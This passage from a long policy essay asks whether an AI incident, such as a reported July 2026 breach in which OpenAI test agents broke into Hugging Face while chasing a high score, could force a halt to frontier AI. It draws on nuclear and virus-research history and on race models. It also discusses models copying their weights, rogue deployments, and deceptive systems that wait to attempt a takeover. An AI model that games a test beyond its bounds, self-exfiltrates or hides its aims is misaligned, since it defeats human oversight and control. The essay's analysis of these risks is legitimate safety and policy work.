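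Amodei also announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. That is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days he had asked Congress to impose on every developer. The difference gives a rough idea of how much less a company will do alone than it says it would accept if its competitors had to do the same.

### Governments, courts and the public

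Politicians responded quickly to the breach, though mostly on the lower rungs of the ladder. By 10 August, members of Congress were stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to an article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office (2026). Its rung will depend on whether the switch shuts down finished models or stops the training of new ones. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reported that on 4 September, state legislators from California, New York and Illinois called the agents' behaviour "a warning shot to us all" and asked AI companies to agree on an industry-wide safety pact. The bill from Sanders and Casar, at rung 6, went much further but remained a proposal.

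After the breach fell outside SB 53, OpenAI urged California to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The company wants developers to give prompt written notice to any organisation whose security their models break through during development or testing. This request responds more directly than any other in the political response to what happened to Hugging Face, which had to discover the intruders for itself. However, it would not affect the training run.

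The breach had less influence on OpenAI's wider policy programme. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, endorsed four Californian bills and said the company had changed its mind on some of them because of the recent jump in capabilities. The bills cover independent safety assessors, the registration of AI auditors, chatbots for young people and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and none of them would halt training. Lehane also called for mandatory national requirements and for shared international standards on when development should slow or stop, which could eventually lead to rungs 6 and 7. OpenAI would have a large say in such standards, but it would also give up some of its freedom to interpret its own.

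The federal government chose voluntary commitments. The companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. An auditor might have noticed that OpenAI was not monitoring its hacking tests, so the accord could make another breach like July's less likely. But the accord is not on the ladder, because checking how a company works neither restricts its products nor stops its training. It is also hard to attribute the accord to the breach alone, because the administration was already briefing companies in early August on a voluntary process for evaluating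 models before release, and much else had happened by the time of the signing.

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The lawsuit especially threatens the step from rung 5 to rung 6, because companies that coordinate their pauses may have to defend that coordination in court, whereas a company that pauses alone has made no agreement with competitors.

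The breach shared public attention with other events. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported a surge of public attention to AI risk that month. Because the surge coincided with the resignation and came roughly two months after the breach, the resignation probably contributed more to it. Still, Coxon's warning might have reached fewer people if agents had not gone rogue that summer.

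In October, an AP-NORC poll found that most American adults thought AI was developing too fast. This is good evidence of what they believed by then, but not of whether or why they had changed their minds. To attribute a change to the breach, a pollster would need to have asked the same question shortly before 21 July and again before Coxon resigned. Even a clear rise between those dates would not show whether people wanted a halt, since someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may be worried about a job or an electricity bill and may never have heard of Hugging Face.

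## How severe an incident must be to compel a halt

Many people expect AI development to continue until it does enormous damage, and expect governments to stop it then. The head of one AI company holds a similar view, according to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI. Whitworth (2025) quotes Russell's account of their conversation in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*. The executive, whom Russell would not name, believed that no company could leave the race on its own and that only government could end it. He doubted that government would do so "unless there's a Chernobyl-scale disaster". He thought such a disaster was the best anyone could hope for, because a much bigger one would follow if governments did not regulate.

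Russell has told the story at least twice more. Gardels, in *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, quotes a very similar version from a podcast. According to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, Russell said at a summit in New Delhi in early 2026 that a disaster of this size "would get governments to regulate". This goes further than the first version, in which a disaster is necessary for regulation, by making it sufficient as well. Both versions are second-hand, and both are about regulation, which could easily mean licences and liability rather than a halt.

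"Chernobyl-scale" is also vague. Russell's examples include a trading attack that causes a global recession, the collapse of communication networks and a small engineered pandemic. He thinks each could kill from thousands to millions of people and cost from several hundred billion dollars to trillions. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, used the same comparison in November 2026, as Kennedy (2026) reported in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*.

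### What Chernobyl halted

Chernobyl is an odd example of a disaster that forces a halt, because the plant itself reopened. One of its four reactors exploded on 26 April 1986. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months, and the fallout drove more than 300,000 people from their homes over the following years. The Soviet Union restarted the other three reactors, and the last ran until December 2000. Italy voted against nuclear power in 1987 and had closed its plants by 1990, while France went on building new ones.

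Governments agreed on two treaties within five months of the Chernobyl accident. One obliges countries to warn their neighbours of a nuclear accident and the other arranges help after one, but neither requires any reactor to close. The treaties came quickly partly because the fallout had crossed many borders and nobody could dispute its source. The International Atomic Energy Agency also already existed, included the Soviet Union, and had experts whom both sides in the Cold War trusted. No international body for AI has comparable standing.

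The 2011 Fukushima accident got the same top rating on the international scale, though its radiation killed very few people, if any. Internationally, it led only to a non-binding plan, but Japan had taken all its reactors out of service, at least temporarily, by May 2012. Germany shut eight of its 17 reactors within months and the last in 2023. Three Mile Island, which killed nobody, had earlier led to a pause in new American licences.

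The number of deaths is therefore a poor guide to which accidents stopped reactors, and political conditions explain more. The Soviet government needed the electricity and did not have to win an election. Germany had a large anti-nuclear movement and had passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power. Its government had extended the reactors' lives only the year before Fukushima, so it could return to the earlier policy.

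### Laboratory lapses and a pandemic

Virus research offers a sharper comparison. *Gain-of-function research* gives a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily, often to learn how it might evolve in nature. Critics fear that an altered pathogen could escape and start a pandemic.

In the summer of 2014, US government laboratories had several safety lapses. Workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax that colleagues believed they had killed. The agency also disclosed that it had contaminated a sample of mild flu with a deadly strain and sent it to another laboratory. Elsewhere, staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room. Nobody fell ill, but on 17 October the White House paused new federal funding for gain-of-function work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous, and asked scientists with existing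 funding to stop voluntarily. The pause lasted until December 2017.

COVID-19 appeared about two years later. It caused an estimated 15 million to 35 million extra deaths, and scientists still disagree about whether the virus came from animals or a laboratory. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a remote chance of a laboratory origin should have been enough to ban the riskiest experiments, which few scientists perform and which have had little benefit. They wrote in August 2025 that such research was continuing around the world, largely unrestricted.

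American policy had already begun to change by then. President Trump signed an executive order on the subject in May 2025, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of medical research, issued notices on 7 May and 18 June to put it into effect, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The White House then missed its own deadline for a permanent policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. Officials approved the policy on 20 July 2026, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, and the government released it eight days later.

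The new policy is much stricter than the 2014 pause. It bans federal funding for seven kinds of work, including experiments that help a pathogen spread or evade the immune system, as the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 reported in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Institutions that break the rules can lose their federal funding and be barred from new life sciences grants for up to five years. But Congress would have to pass a law before the government could control privately funded research, and there is still no global ban.

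Neither the lapses nor COVID-19 led to a global ban on the research, but both contributed to American restrictions. The US government acted about three months after the lapses. COVID-19 increased the fears that eventually led to a broader American ban, but the government took more than six years from the start of the pandemic to adopt a permanent one. People often say that a harmless lapse stopped the research and a catastrophe did not, but the greatest difference was how quickly the government acted.

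The difficulty of establishing the cause probably explains much of the delay. In 2014 the laboratories admitted their mistakes, so nobody had to prove them. After COVID-19, people disagreed about whether research had caused the harm, and the disagreement became political. In April 2025, before scientists had settled the question, the White House published a web page asserting that the virus came from a laboratory, and the executive order followed a few weeks later. The administration's belief about the cause was enough for it to act, but a halt on that basis may not survive the next election.

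Closeness to the research mattered too. Although none of the 2014 lapses happened in a gain-of-function experiment, they showed that some of the country's best laboratories could make elementary mistakes, and the case for riskier experiments assumed that good laboratories would contain the pathogens. There was also already a proposal to stop. Scientists had argued about these experiments since 2011, when two teams altered bird flu so that it could spread between ferrets, and flu researchers had voluntarily suspended such work for about a year. Officials could also concentrate on laboratory safety after the lapses, whereas in 2020 they had to find ventilators and vaccines.

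Severity may also have made the response less precise. About half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the new policy is so vague that it could be too loose or too strict. A pause planned before a disaster might have been better targeted, though critics also faulted the 2014 pause for stopping useful work, and NIH exempted some projects from it.

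Two episodes from one country can't establish a rule. They also make halting AI look easier than it would be, because the government could stop much of this virus research by withdrawing its funding, whereas private investors fund frontier AI. The 2014 pause most resembles OpenAI's 2026 pause of some training after a breach that caused no deaths. In both cases nobody disputed the cause, and the embarrassed organisation could order the pause itself.

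### Eight conditions for a warning shot

In 2026 some advocates of an immediate halt to frontier development listed eight conditions that an event would have to meet before it led to effective action against superintelligence:

1. **Likely.** The event can plausibly happen.
2. **Timely.** It happens while there is still time to act.
3. **Visceral.** It makes a strong impression.
4. **Sudden.** People experience it as a single moment and do not get used to it gradually.
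5. **Unexpected.** It surprises people enough to make them reconsider what they believed.
6. **Attributed to AI.** People think AI caused it, whether or not they are right.
7. **Backlash.** It turns people against further AI development instead of making them want more AI.
8. **Response available.** Somebody has a workable policy ready and the standing to promote it.

They discussed events including a pandemic and a cyberattack on infrastructure, but left an AI escape for later work. They left the eighth condition out of their assessments because they thought it depended little on the type of event. The table summarises their judgements. Entries in italics are not theirs and are more tentative. "Escape" here means that a model copies itself onto computers its developer does not control and keeps running there.

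| Condition | Pandemic started with AI's help | AI-assisted attack on power or water | AI escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | Plausible | Yes | *Plausible* |
| Timely | Doubtful, as the disease could absorb governments' attention | *Probably, as existing models can already help attackers* | *Doubtful, as people may no longer be able to shut it down* |
| Visceral | Yes | Yes, if daily life stops | *Not unless it hurts people* |
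| Sudden | Yes | Doubtful, as people are getting used to cyberattacks | *Yes, if the developer announces it promptly* |
| Unexpected | Yes | Not unless the harm or AI's part in it is extraordinary | *Yes to most people, less so to specialists* |
| Attributed to AI | Doubtful | Yes | *Yes, if records survive* |
| Backlash | Unlikely, as people will want AI's help with the disease | Doubtful, as people will want AI for defence | *Likely* |
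| Response available | *Yes, but mainly vaccines and DNA screening* | *Yes, but mainly better security* | *Partly, as draft treaties and bills exist* |

Greater severity would improve few of these entries. People would feel a worse pandemic more strongly, but it would be no easier to trace to a chatbot, and governments would have even less time for AI policy. A longer power cut might eventually cause a backlash by convincing people that AI cannot defend them against AI. The escape does best on attribution and backlash, where the pandemic does worst, but it might harm nobody at first.

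A technically serious attack doesn't always leave a strong impression on the public either. In 2015, hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security world remember it. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, damaged no equipment and never reached the pipeline's controls. But the company shut the pipeline down as a precaution, and the resulting queues at petrol stations made the attack one of the most widely felt cyberattacks in American history.

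The advocates concluded that warning shots may well never produce an adequate response, and that people should act without waiting for one. This conclusion suits their politics, but the reasoning is fairly good. If an event had an independent 80% chance of meeting each of the eight conditions, it would meet all of them only about 17% of the time. The chances are not independent, however. An event that shocks people is more likely to produce a backlash, for instance, so the true figure could be considerably higher.

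The list is also too demanding for smaller halts. The 2014 laboratory lapses were hardly visceral, since nobody fell ill, but they still led to a three-year pause. An international halt would be expensive and many governments would have to accept it, so an event probably needs to meet most of these conditions to bring one about. An undisputed cause and an available response may be enough for a pause that one organisation can order.

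### A race in which the size of the disaster cancels out

The complaint that no company can leave the race alone has a mathematical version. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models two players, such as the United States and China, racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in the model gives the winner a decisive advantage. Whoever deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. The model uses five quantities:

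- *V* is the value of a safe AGI.
- *π* is the probability that the AGI is safe, which rises with the time spent on safety research.
- *D* is the harm each player suffers if it is not safe.
- *I* is the cost of deploying it.
- *S* is the follower's share of the prize.

The payoffs are

**Leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I**

**Follower = SπV − (1 − π)D**

The expected cost of disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines because a disaster would hurt both players equally, whichever of them caused it. A player decides whether to go first by comparing the two payoffs, and the disaster disappears when one is subtracted from the other:

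**Leader − Follower = (1 − 2S)πV − I**

The players are indifferent when this difference is zero, which happens when V = I ÷ [(1 − 2S)π]. If V is higher, each player wants to go first, no matter how large D is.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the winner takes everything (S = 0), a safe AGI is worth 30, deploying it costs 10, and it has an 80% chance of being safe. The expected prize is then 0.8 × 30 = 24.

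| Harm to each player if it fails | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff | Advantage of going first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24 − 10 − 10 = 4 | −10 | 14 |
| 100 | 24 − 20 − 10 = −6 | −20 | 14 |
| 500 | 24 − 100 − 10 = −86 | −100 | 14 |

In the last two rows, the leader expects to lose by deploying, but to lose even more by letting the other player deploy. The paper calls the range of prizes for which this happens the *suicide region*, and a worse disaster widens it. With these numbers, the leader does better by going first than second once V passes 12.5. If the harm is 100, the leader expects to gain from deploying only when V passes 37.5, so the region runs from 12.5 to 37.5. If the harm is 500, it runs from 12.5 to 137.5.

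The paper therefore predicts that a warning shot alone will not stop the race. It might convince both players that a disaster would do 500 units of harm rather than 100, but the advantage of going first would still be 14.

A warning can speed up the race if each player trusts itself more than its rival. Suppose each thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance. Going first then seems to reduce the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points. That adds 10 to the advantage of going first if the harm from a disaster is 100, and 50 if the harm is 500. So the more harm a player expects from a disaster, the more reason it has to hurry. Anthropic's argument for withdrawing its promise to pause has much the same form.

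### When severity matters again

The harm cancels because each player compares going first with going second, which makes sense if somebody is certain to deploy. If both could agree to wait, each would compare deploying with nobody deploying, and the harm would no longer cancel.

Suppose that waiting gives both players 0. When the harm is 50, a player that breaks the agreement and deploys alone expects to gain 4, so neither can trust the other. When the harm is 100, that player expects to lose 6, so each has a reason to wait as long as it expects the other to wait. A warning shot that raised both players' estimates of the harm from 50 to 100 could therefore make an agreement possible. In a study for the RAND Corporation, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) similarly found that cooperation can be stable when the cost of misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. *Strategic Preemption*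 replies that their model describes players who have not started racing, whereas rivals already racing assume that the other side will continue. On that view, a more severe incident helps only if each side can verify that the other has stopped.

The cancellation also applies only to the size of a disaster, not its probability. An AGI that fails wins no prize, so evidence that failure is likely discourages the players. If an incident convinced both of them that their systems had only a 30% chance of being safe, the expected prize would fall from 24 to 9, which is less than the cost of deployment, and neither would want to go first. A harmless breakout that revealed a deep flaw in training could therefore deter them more than a deadly accident with an obvious repair. The sceptics who told forecasting researchers that two great disasters would raise their estimates of extinction risk were revising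 a probability, which is the kind of change that could slow the race in this model.

*Liability* restores the effect of severity more directly, because only the leader pays it. In the example, the advantage of going first is 14 and the chance of failure is 20%, so a penalty of more than 70 for failure would remove the advantage. If a court made the leader pay a fixed share of the damage, the penalty would grow with the harm. With a share of 80%, the leader would pay 40 for a harm of 50, which is too little to deter it, and 80 for a harm of 100, which is more than enough.

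Stopping every deployment that is bad for the two players together would take a penalty of twice D, because a leader normally ignores the harm to its rival. No company could pay for a global catastrophe, and the worst kind would leave no one to collect the money. *Strategic Preemption* therefore proposes that developers deposit money in advance and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. In its equations, however, the penalty applies only when the AGI fails. If the penalty were certain, it could be much smaller, and anything above 14 would be enough in the example. Sharing the prize would also help, because neither player would gain from going first if the follower were guaranteed about 30% of it.

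Even if a disaster doesn't frighten the racers into stopping, it may frighten legislators into using these remedies to change what the racers can gain or lose. *Strategic Preemption* accepts this exception. The remedies are easier to apply to companies, which have a government above them, than to the United States and China, which do not.

Severity can also matter without any new law if each player's own haste adds to the danger. Suppose that two developers will both deploy eventually and each is deciding whether to hurry. Hurrying is worth 14 to the one that does it and adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a disaster, whatever the other does. The danger from the rival's haste still cancels, because a developer faces it either way, but the danger from its own haste does not. A developer should hurry only if

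**14 > 0.1 × D**

which means only if the harm to itself is less than 140. An incident that raised its estimate of the harm from 100 to 200 would persuade it to slow down, even if its rival did not. It would still slow down too late for the common good, because hurrying harms the rival as much as itself. Counting both, it should slow down once the harm to each passes 70.

How much risk one developer adds by rushing depends on what its rivals would do. If a rival would deploy an equally dangerous system a week later anyway, slowing down might lower the risk by 1 point instead of 10, and only a harm above 1,400 would justify the delay. Frontier AI probably involves both risks that rivals would create anyway and risks that they would not. A company that tests agents in a badly sealed environment creates a danger that its competitors would not have created, while a company that reaches a dangerous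 capability first may be only a few months ahead of someone else.

OpenAI's conduct after the July breach is easier to understand on this second model. OpenAI had run the careless test, paid for the investigation and faced the embarrassment, so it bore much of the harm while its competitors did not. A far larger disaster that hurt every company equally might have given OpenAI less reason to pause alone.

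## Whether such an incident can be survived and recovered from

A disaster can lead to a useful halt only if people can still carry one out afterwards. An incident is *survivable* if society and its institutions can still function, and *recoverable* if people can still remove the cause and choose a different course.

Suppose hospitals in twenty countries let one company's model set the doses on their infusion pumps, and a faulty update kills 40,000 patients in a weekend. On Monday the company switches the model off and nurses set the pumps by hand. The dead can't be brought back, but the disaster is survivable and recoverable because the deaths stop, engineers can study the faulty version, and governments can still ban such systems or stop the training of new ones.

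Suppose a model copies its own weights to rented computers in several countries and pays the rent by doing freelance programming under false names. It hurts nobody, and society carries on as before, so the escape is survivable. But the developer can shut down only the copies on its own machines and can't find the others. The escape isn't recoverable, because nobody can remove the cause, and the copies may later multiply or improve. Published weights can't be recalled either, but a downloaded model normally runs only while somebody chooses to run it.

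A halt to training would come too late for the second case. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) points out that once developers have trained a dangerous system, limits on training matter less and governments have to concentrate on *inference*, the running of finished models.

### What recovery needs

Recovery requires that no copies of the system are running outside human control. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that early that year, agents inside the leading companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company was determined to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

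If copies had already spread around the world, there would be no reliable way to get rid of them. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three things the United States could try quickly and alone:

- **Destroying electronics with nuclear explosions in space.** Covering a tenth of the Earth's land with a strong electromagnetic pulse would take about 150 explosions. A windowless building with metal siding would weaken the pulse tenfold, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a war.
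- **Shutting down the internet.** This would disrupt services that people need to live, and the network has so many routes that parts of it would probably keep working.
- **Releasing another AI to hunt the first.** Nobody knows whether this would work, and the hunter might itself escape control.

Vermeer concluded that preventing such a spread matters most. A shutdown switch would help before the system spreads. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* reports that the AI Kill Switch Act, proposed by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to be able to turn off their AI systems quickly, including after a loss of control. That would work well for the infusion pumps, but a company's switch could not turn off copies on other people's computers. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reported that researchers do not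 yet know whether people can stop a system designed to evade them.

Institutions also have to be able to act, which is hard if they don't know whom to act against. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that the RAND Corporation ran four times, in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI itself. Many thought that if the AI was responsible, it had already spread too far for any response to work. Participants wanted faster analysis, sturdier infrastructure and a detailed plan, all of which a government has to prepare before an attack.

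Finally, the economy has to be able to do without the system. The nurses could take over the pumps because they still knew how to set them. A hospital that has relied on the model for ten years may employ nobody who knows how, and switching the model off might then kill more patients than leaving it on. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues for making resilience a core part of national AI strategy as countries build AI into complex economic and social systems. A country resilient enough to manage without a model for a month can switch it off on suspicion, without waiting for proof.

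### The dilemma of Yudkowsky and Soares

An incident that leads to a recoverable halt has to be alarming enough to make governments act but mild enough to leave them in control. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI will produce one that also warns people about the right danger. They argue that the failure of a system weak enough for people to catch and stop will not implicate superintelligence, and people will probably draw some other lesson. They write that "superintelligences don't give warning shots," because a system strong enough to implicate superintelligence will not make a clumsy mistake while people can still stop it.

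They also reject the hope that harm will grow in proportion to ability, giving people time to react. They argue that a system a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet, just as early primates did not get a tenth of the way to the moon.

The first half of the dilemma is too strong. A weak system's failure can count against the method that produced it if developers will use the same method to train stronger systems. The agents in the July breach were far from superintelligent, but their conduct was evidence about what reinforcement learning can teach. Yudkowsky and Soares also accept that politicians might use a minor disaster to justify a ban if they had already prepared one. They compare this to the United States toppling the government of Iraq after the attacks of 11 September 2001, whose origins were largely unrelated to Iraq, though a response is not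 good merely because it was prepared in advance.

Whether such an incident can be survived and recovered from depends on how wide the gap is between a harmless system and an unstoppable one. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, wrote in *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios?* that there is only a "very narrow range" between AI too stupid to do frightening damage and AI too smart to fail at a takeover. He thought a system within that range would probably know it was there and wait before attempting a takeover.

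One reply is that AI abilities are uneven. METR found that agents could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but were much weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and predicting an adversary's actions. A system like that might do great damage well before it could hide its intentions. METR's finding is decent evidence about the agents of early 2026, but developers have commercial reasons to improve strategic judgement, and stealth could improve along with it.

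Another reply is that a model may have little to gain by waiting. Developers replace their models every few months, and a model whose successor would not share its aims might prefer a poor chance now to no chance later. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* describes a model that would have to secretly solve the alignment problem for its own successor to preserve its goals. If that looked too risky, it might flee early. Kokotajlo thought a gamble of this kind, with perhaps a 1% chance of success, was the most plausible route to a warning shot, but he gave it only about a 5% chance of happening.

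The early gamble makes less sense if the model expects its successor to share its aims. Evan Hubinger has suggested several reasons the successor might. Developers often build a new model by training an old one further, which may leave the old model's aims mostly intact. They may use the old model to help build the new one. Even when they train a new model from scratch, similar training may produce similar aims.

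A system might also misjudge its chances. One person who answered Kokotajlo imagined an AI that wrecks the data centre it is running on because it does not understand that it depends on physical machines. Such an AI could do a lot of damage and still fail. This mistake is harder to imagine in a system that understands computers well enough to break into them, but a capable system could still overestimate its abilities in an unfamiliar situation.

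Another respondent expected many less dramatic failures, such as AI employees embezzling money and AI assistants threatening their users, and thought these would convince most people that there was a serious problem. But the respondent also thought that developers would gradually eliminate the visible failures until only those of patient, treacherous AIs were left. If so, the best evidence will come early, and a later period with few visible failures will be hard to interpret.

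### Weak and strong warning shots

Kokotajlo, Hubinger and Rohin Shah argued about much the same problem online around the time of GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. Hubinger thought there would probably be no warning shot for deception. He argued that if the first advanced system was deceptive and its developers missed this during training, its many copies could coordinate and turn on people all at once, with irreversible results.

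Shah replied that this assumed a sudden jump in ability, from systems that could barely deceive anyone to systems that could carry out a perfectly coordinated revolt. If abilities grew gradually, he expected clumsy deceptions first, as happens with people.

Kokotajlo answered that no jump was necessary, and gave the example of a captain who suspects the crew may mutiny. The crew's resentment and strength may grow gradually, but the captain probably gets no warning, because sensible mutineers keep quiet until they can win. The outcome depends on the order in which AI systems gain abilities. If they learn to deceive people and to judge their own chances before they are able to take over, their first attempt should succeed.

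Shah agreed that this was plausible for takeovers but didn't think it mattered much, because he expected milder warnings to be enough. Kokotajlo called an attempted takeover that fails a "strong" warning shot and anything milder a "weak" one. He expected weak warning shots to make companies and governments only moderately more careful. Shah thought they would make them much more careful, unless people were already being very cautious.

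Shah also estimated how likely each kind of warning was, assuming that abilities grow without a sudden jump and that nobody has solved the problem by the time systems able to do such things are doing a significant amount of work.

| Severity | One of Shah's examples | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Minor damage, mostly to trust | A cleaning robot sweeps dust under the rug, knowing that its owner would object | 95% |
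| Comparable to a crime | An AI that runs a company embezzles money | 90% |
| Major damage | An AI blows up an "enemy building" and hides its plan from everyone | 60% |
| Strong warning shot | An AI tries and fails to take over the world | 20% |

He said he gave 20% mostly because he could not rule the event out. They also disagreed partly because they defined the event differently. Hubinger counted only obvious real-world harm by a deployed model, and contrasted studying meltdowns in a laboratory with having Chernobyl as an example. Shah was willing to count a failure that developers caught during training, if it could create a consensus among experts. Kokotajlo had been thinking of deaths or the loss of millions of dollars, but moved toward Shah's definition during the discussion.

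The July breach belongs around the second row of the table. An article from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), argued that a person who did what the agents did would have committed a felony. Shah was right that AI systems would do something this serious without trying to take over the world. But the response so far, a partial pause at one company and a number of bills, looks more like the moderate caution Kokotajlo predicted.

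Hubinger's claim is harder to test. METR knew of no case outside artificial tests in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power, but one would expect the same result whether models had no such aims or were hiding them until they could succeed.

### The odds of a recoverable disaster coming first

Some disasters roughly follow a *power law*, under which the chance that an event exceeds severity *x* is proportional to x⁻ᵃ. The higher the exponent *a*, the rarer severe events are compared with mild ones.

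Let *C* be the lowest severity that would compel a halt and *U* the lowest from which people could not recover. The share of events worse than *C* is proportional to C⁻ᵃ, and the share worse than *U* to U⁻ᵃ. Subtracting gives the events that would compel a halt and still be recoverable. Therefore

**events between C and U ÷ events beyond U = (C⁻ᵃ − U⁻ᵃ) ÷ U⁻ᵃ = (U/C)ᵃ − 1**

Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 deaths (*C*) would force a halt and a billion (*U*) would make recovery impossible, so that U/C is 100,000. If events are independent, the first event worse than *C* has a (C/U)ᵃ chance of also being worse than *U*.

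| Exponent a | Recoverable disasters for each unrecoverable one | Chance that the first is unrecoverable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99,999 | 0.001% |
| 0.5 | about 315 | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | about 2 | 32% |

With an exponent of 0.5, a recoverable disaster would very probably come before an unrecoverable one, though waiting to learn from it would be cruel. With an exponent of 0.1, there would be nearly a one in three chance that the first disaster was unrecoverable.

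*Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* found an exponent of about 1 for historical fast-moving catastrophes that killed at least 1% of the population. Those that killed 1% happened about twice a century, and those that killed 10% about once in five centuries. Smaller catastrophes were less common than an exponent of 1 predicts. Those that killed 0.1% were only about four times as frequent as those that killed 1%, which implies an exponent of about 0.6 in that range. Even an exponent of 0.6 would mean roughly 1,000 recoverable disasters for each unrecoverable one.

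AI disasters may not follow the historical pattern, though. The number of deaths is a poor measure of whether people can recover, since the escaped freelance programmer is beyond *U* without having killed anyone. A power law also assumes that nothing chooses when the events happen. That is true of earthquakes, but an AI system that can judge its chances might wait. It would avoid causing the disasters between *C* and *U*, because those would alert people without giving it control.

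In the example, an exponent of 0.5 implies 315 recoverable disasters and one unrecoverable one. Suppose that nine tenths of the 315 would have come from systems that can wait, and that these systems do wait. About 32 recoverable disasters remain. If one in ten of the waiting systems later succeeds, that adds about 28 unrecoverable disasters, for a total of 29. The ratio of recoverable to unrecoverable disasters is then roughly even, down from 315 to 1.

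The historical pattern is probably a better guide to accidents than to deliberately timed disasters. But accidents are also the disasters that people can most often respond to by fixing what went wrong, so the calculation is most reassuring about the disasters least likely to justify a halt.

### Disasters that weaken the response

A disaster that people could in principle recover from may still leave them less able to govern AI. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* raises this possibility for a pandemic that a terrorist starts with a chatbot's help. Frontier development might continue at nearly its old pace while governments dealt with the disease, and AI systems could be much stronger by the time officials returned to AI policy.

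A cyberattack on power or water could have a similar effect for a different reason. If a hostile country were responsible, the attack would probably be part of a larger crisis, and people would be angry at that country rather than at AI. Their government would want better AI for its own forces. It would also find it much harder to negotiate an international halt, which requires rivals to let each other check their data centres.

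The emergency remedies would do further damage. Vermeer notes that an electromagnetic pulse would destroy power grids and communications that people might need to keep fighting the AI.

The range of useful disasters is thus narrower than the gap between *C* and *U*. Near the top of that gap, a disaster might convince everyone that AI development should stop while leaving too few working institutions to stop it. This is one reason against hoping for a large warning, even if small ones get ignored.

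### Near misses

The most promising kind of incident is a near miss that provides strong evidence and does little damage. For example, engineers might catch a model copying its weights to an outside server without being told to, and have complete logs of the event and no surviving copy. If outside investigators then reproduced the behaviour in other companies' models, the evidence would be stronger than many deadly accidents could provide. The official who began with a 10% probability of loss of control needed a likelihood ratio of nine to reach 50%, and an incident could provide that without killing anyone.

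A near miss like this also avoids the problem with the severity calculation, because it is alarming for what it reveals rather than for the harm it does. But it still depends on catching the model, which would not happen if the model were good enough at hiding.

The July breach was a partial example, since it did limited damage and OpenAI could still shut the agents down, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. It fell short as evidence of a coming loss of control. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, as reported in Astral Codex Ten, distinguishes an AI that misbehaves from a truly rogue one, which has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. The agents were trying to get a high test score, so the breach was strong evidence that models misbehave but weaker evidence that they would resist people trying to stop them.

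A near miss may fail to compel a halt because few people feel it. Sam Altman, whose company's agents had escaped, called the breach the first he had experienced "viscerally" and said that it had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A legislator who read about the breach had no power cut, sick relative or lost savings to make it real. Near misses may therefore best persuade the people closest to them, who can order a pause at one company but not an international halt.

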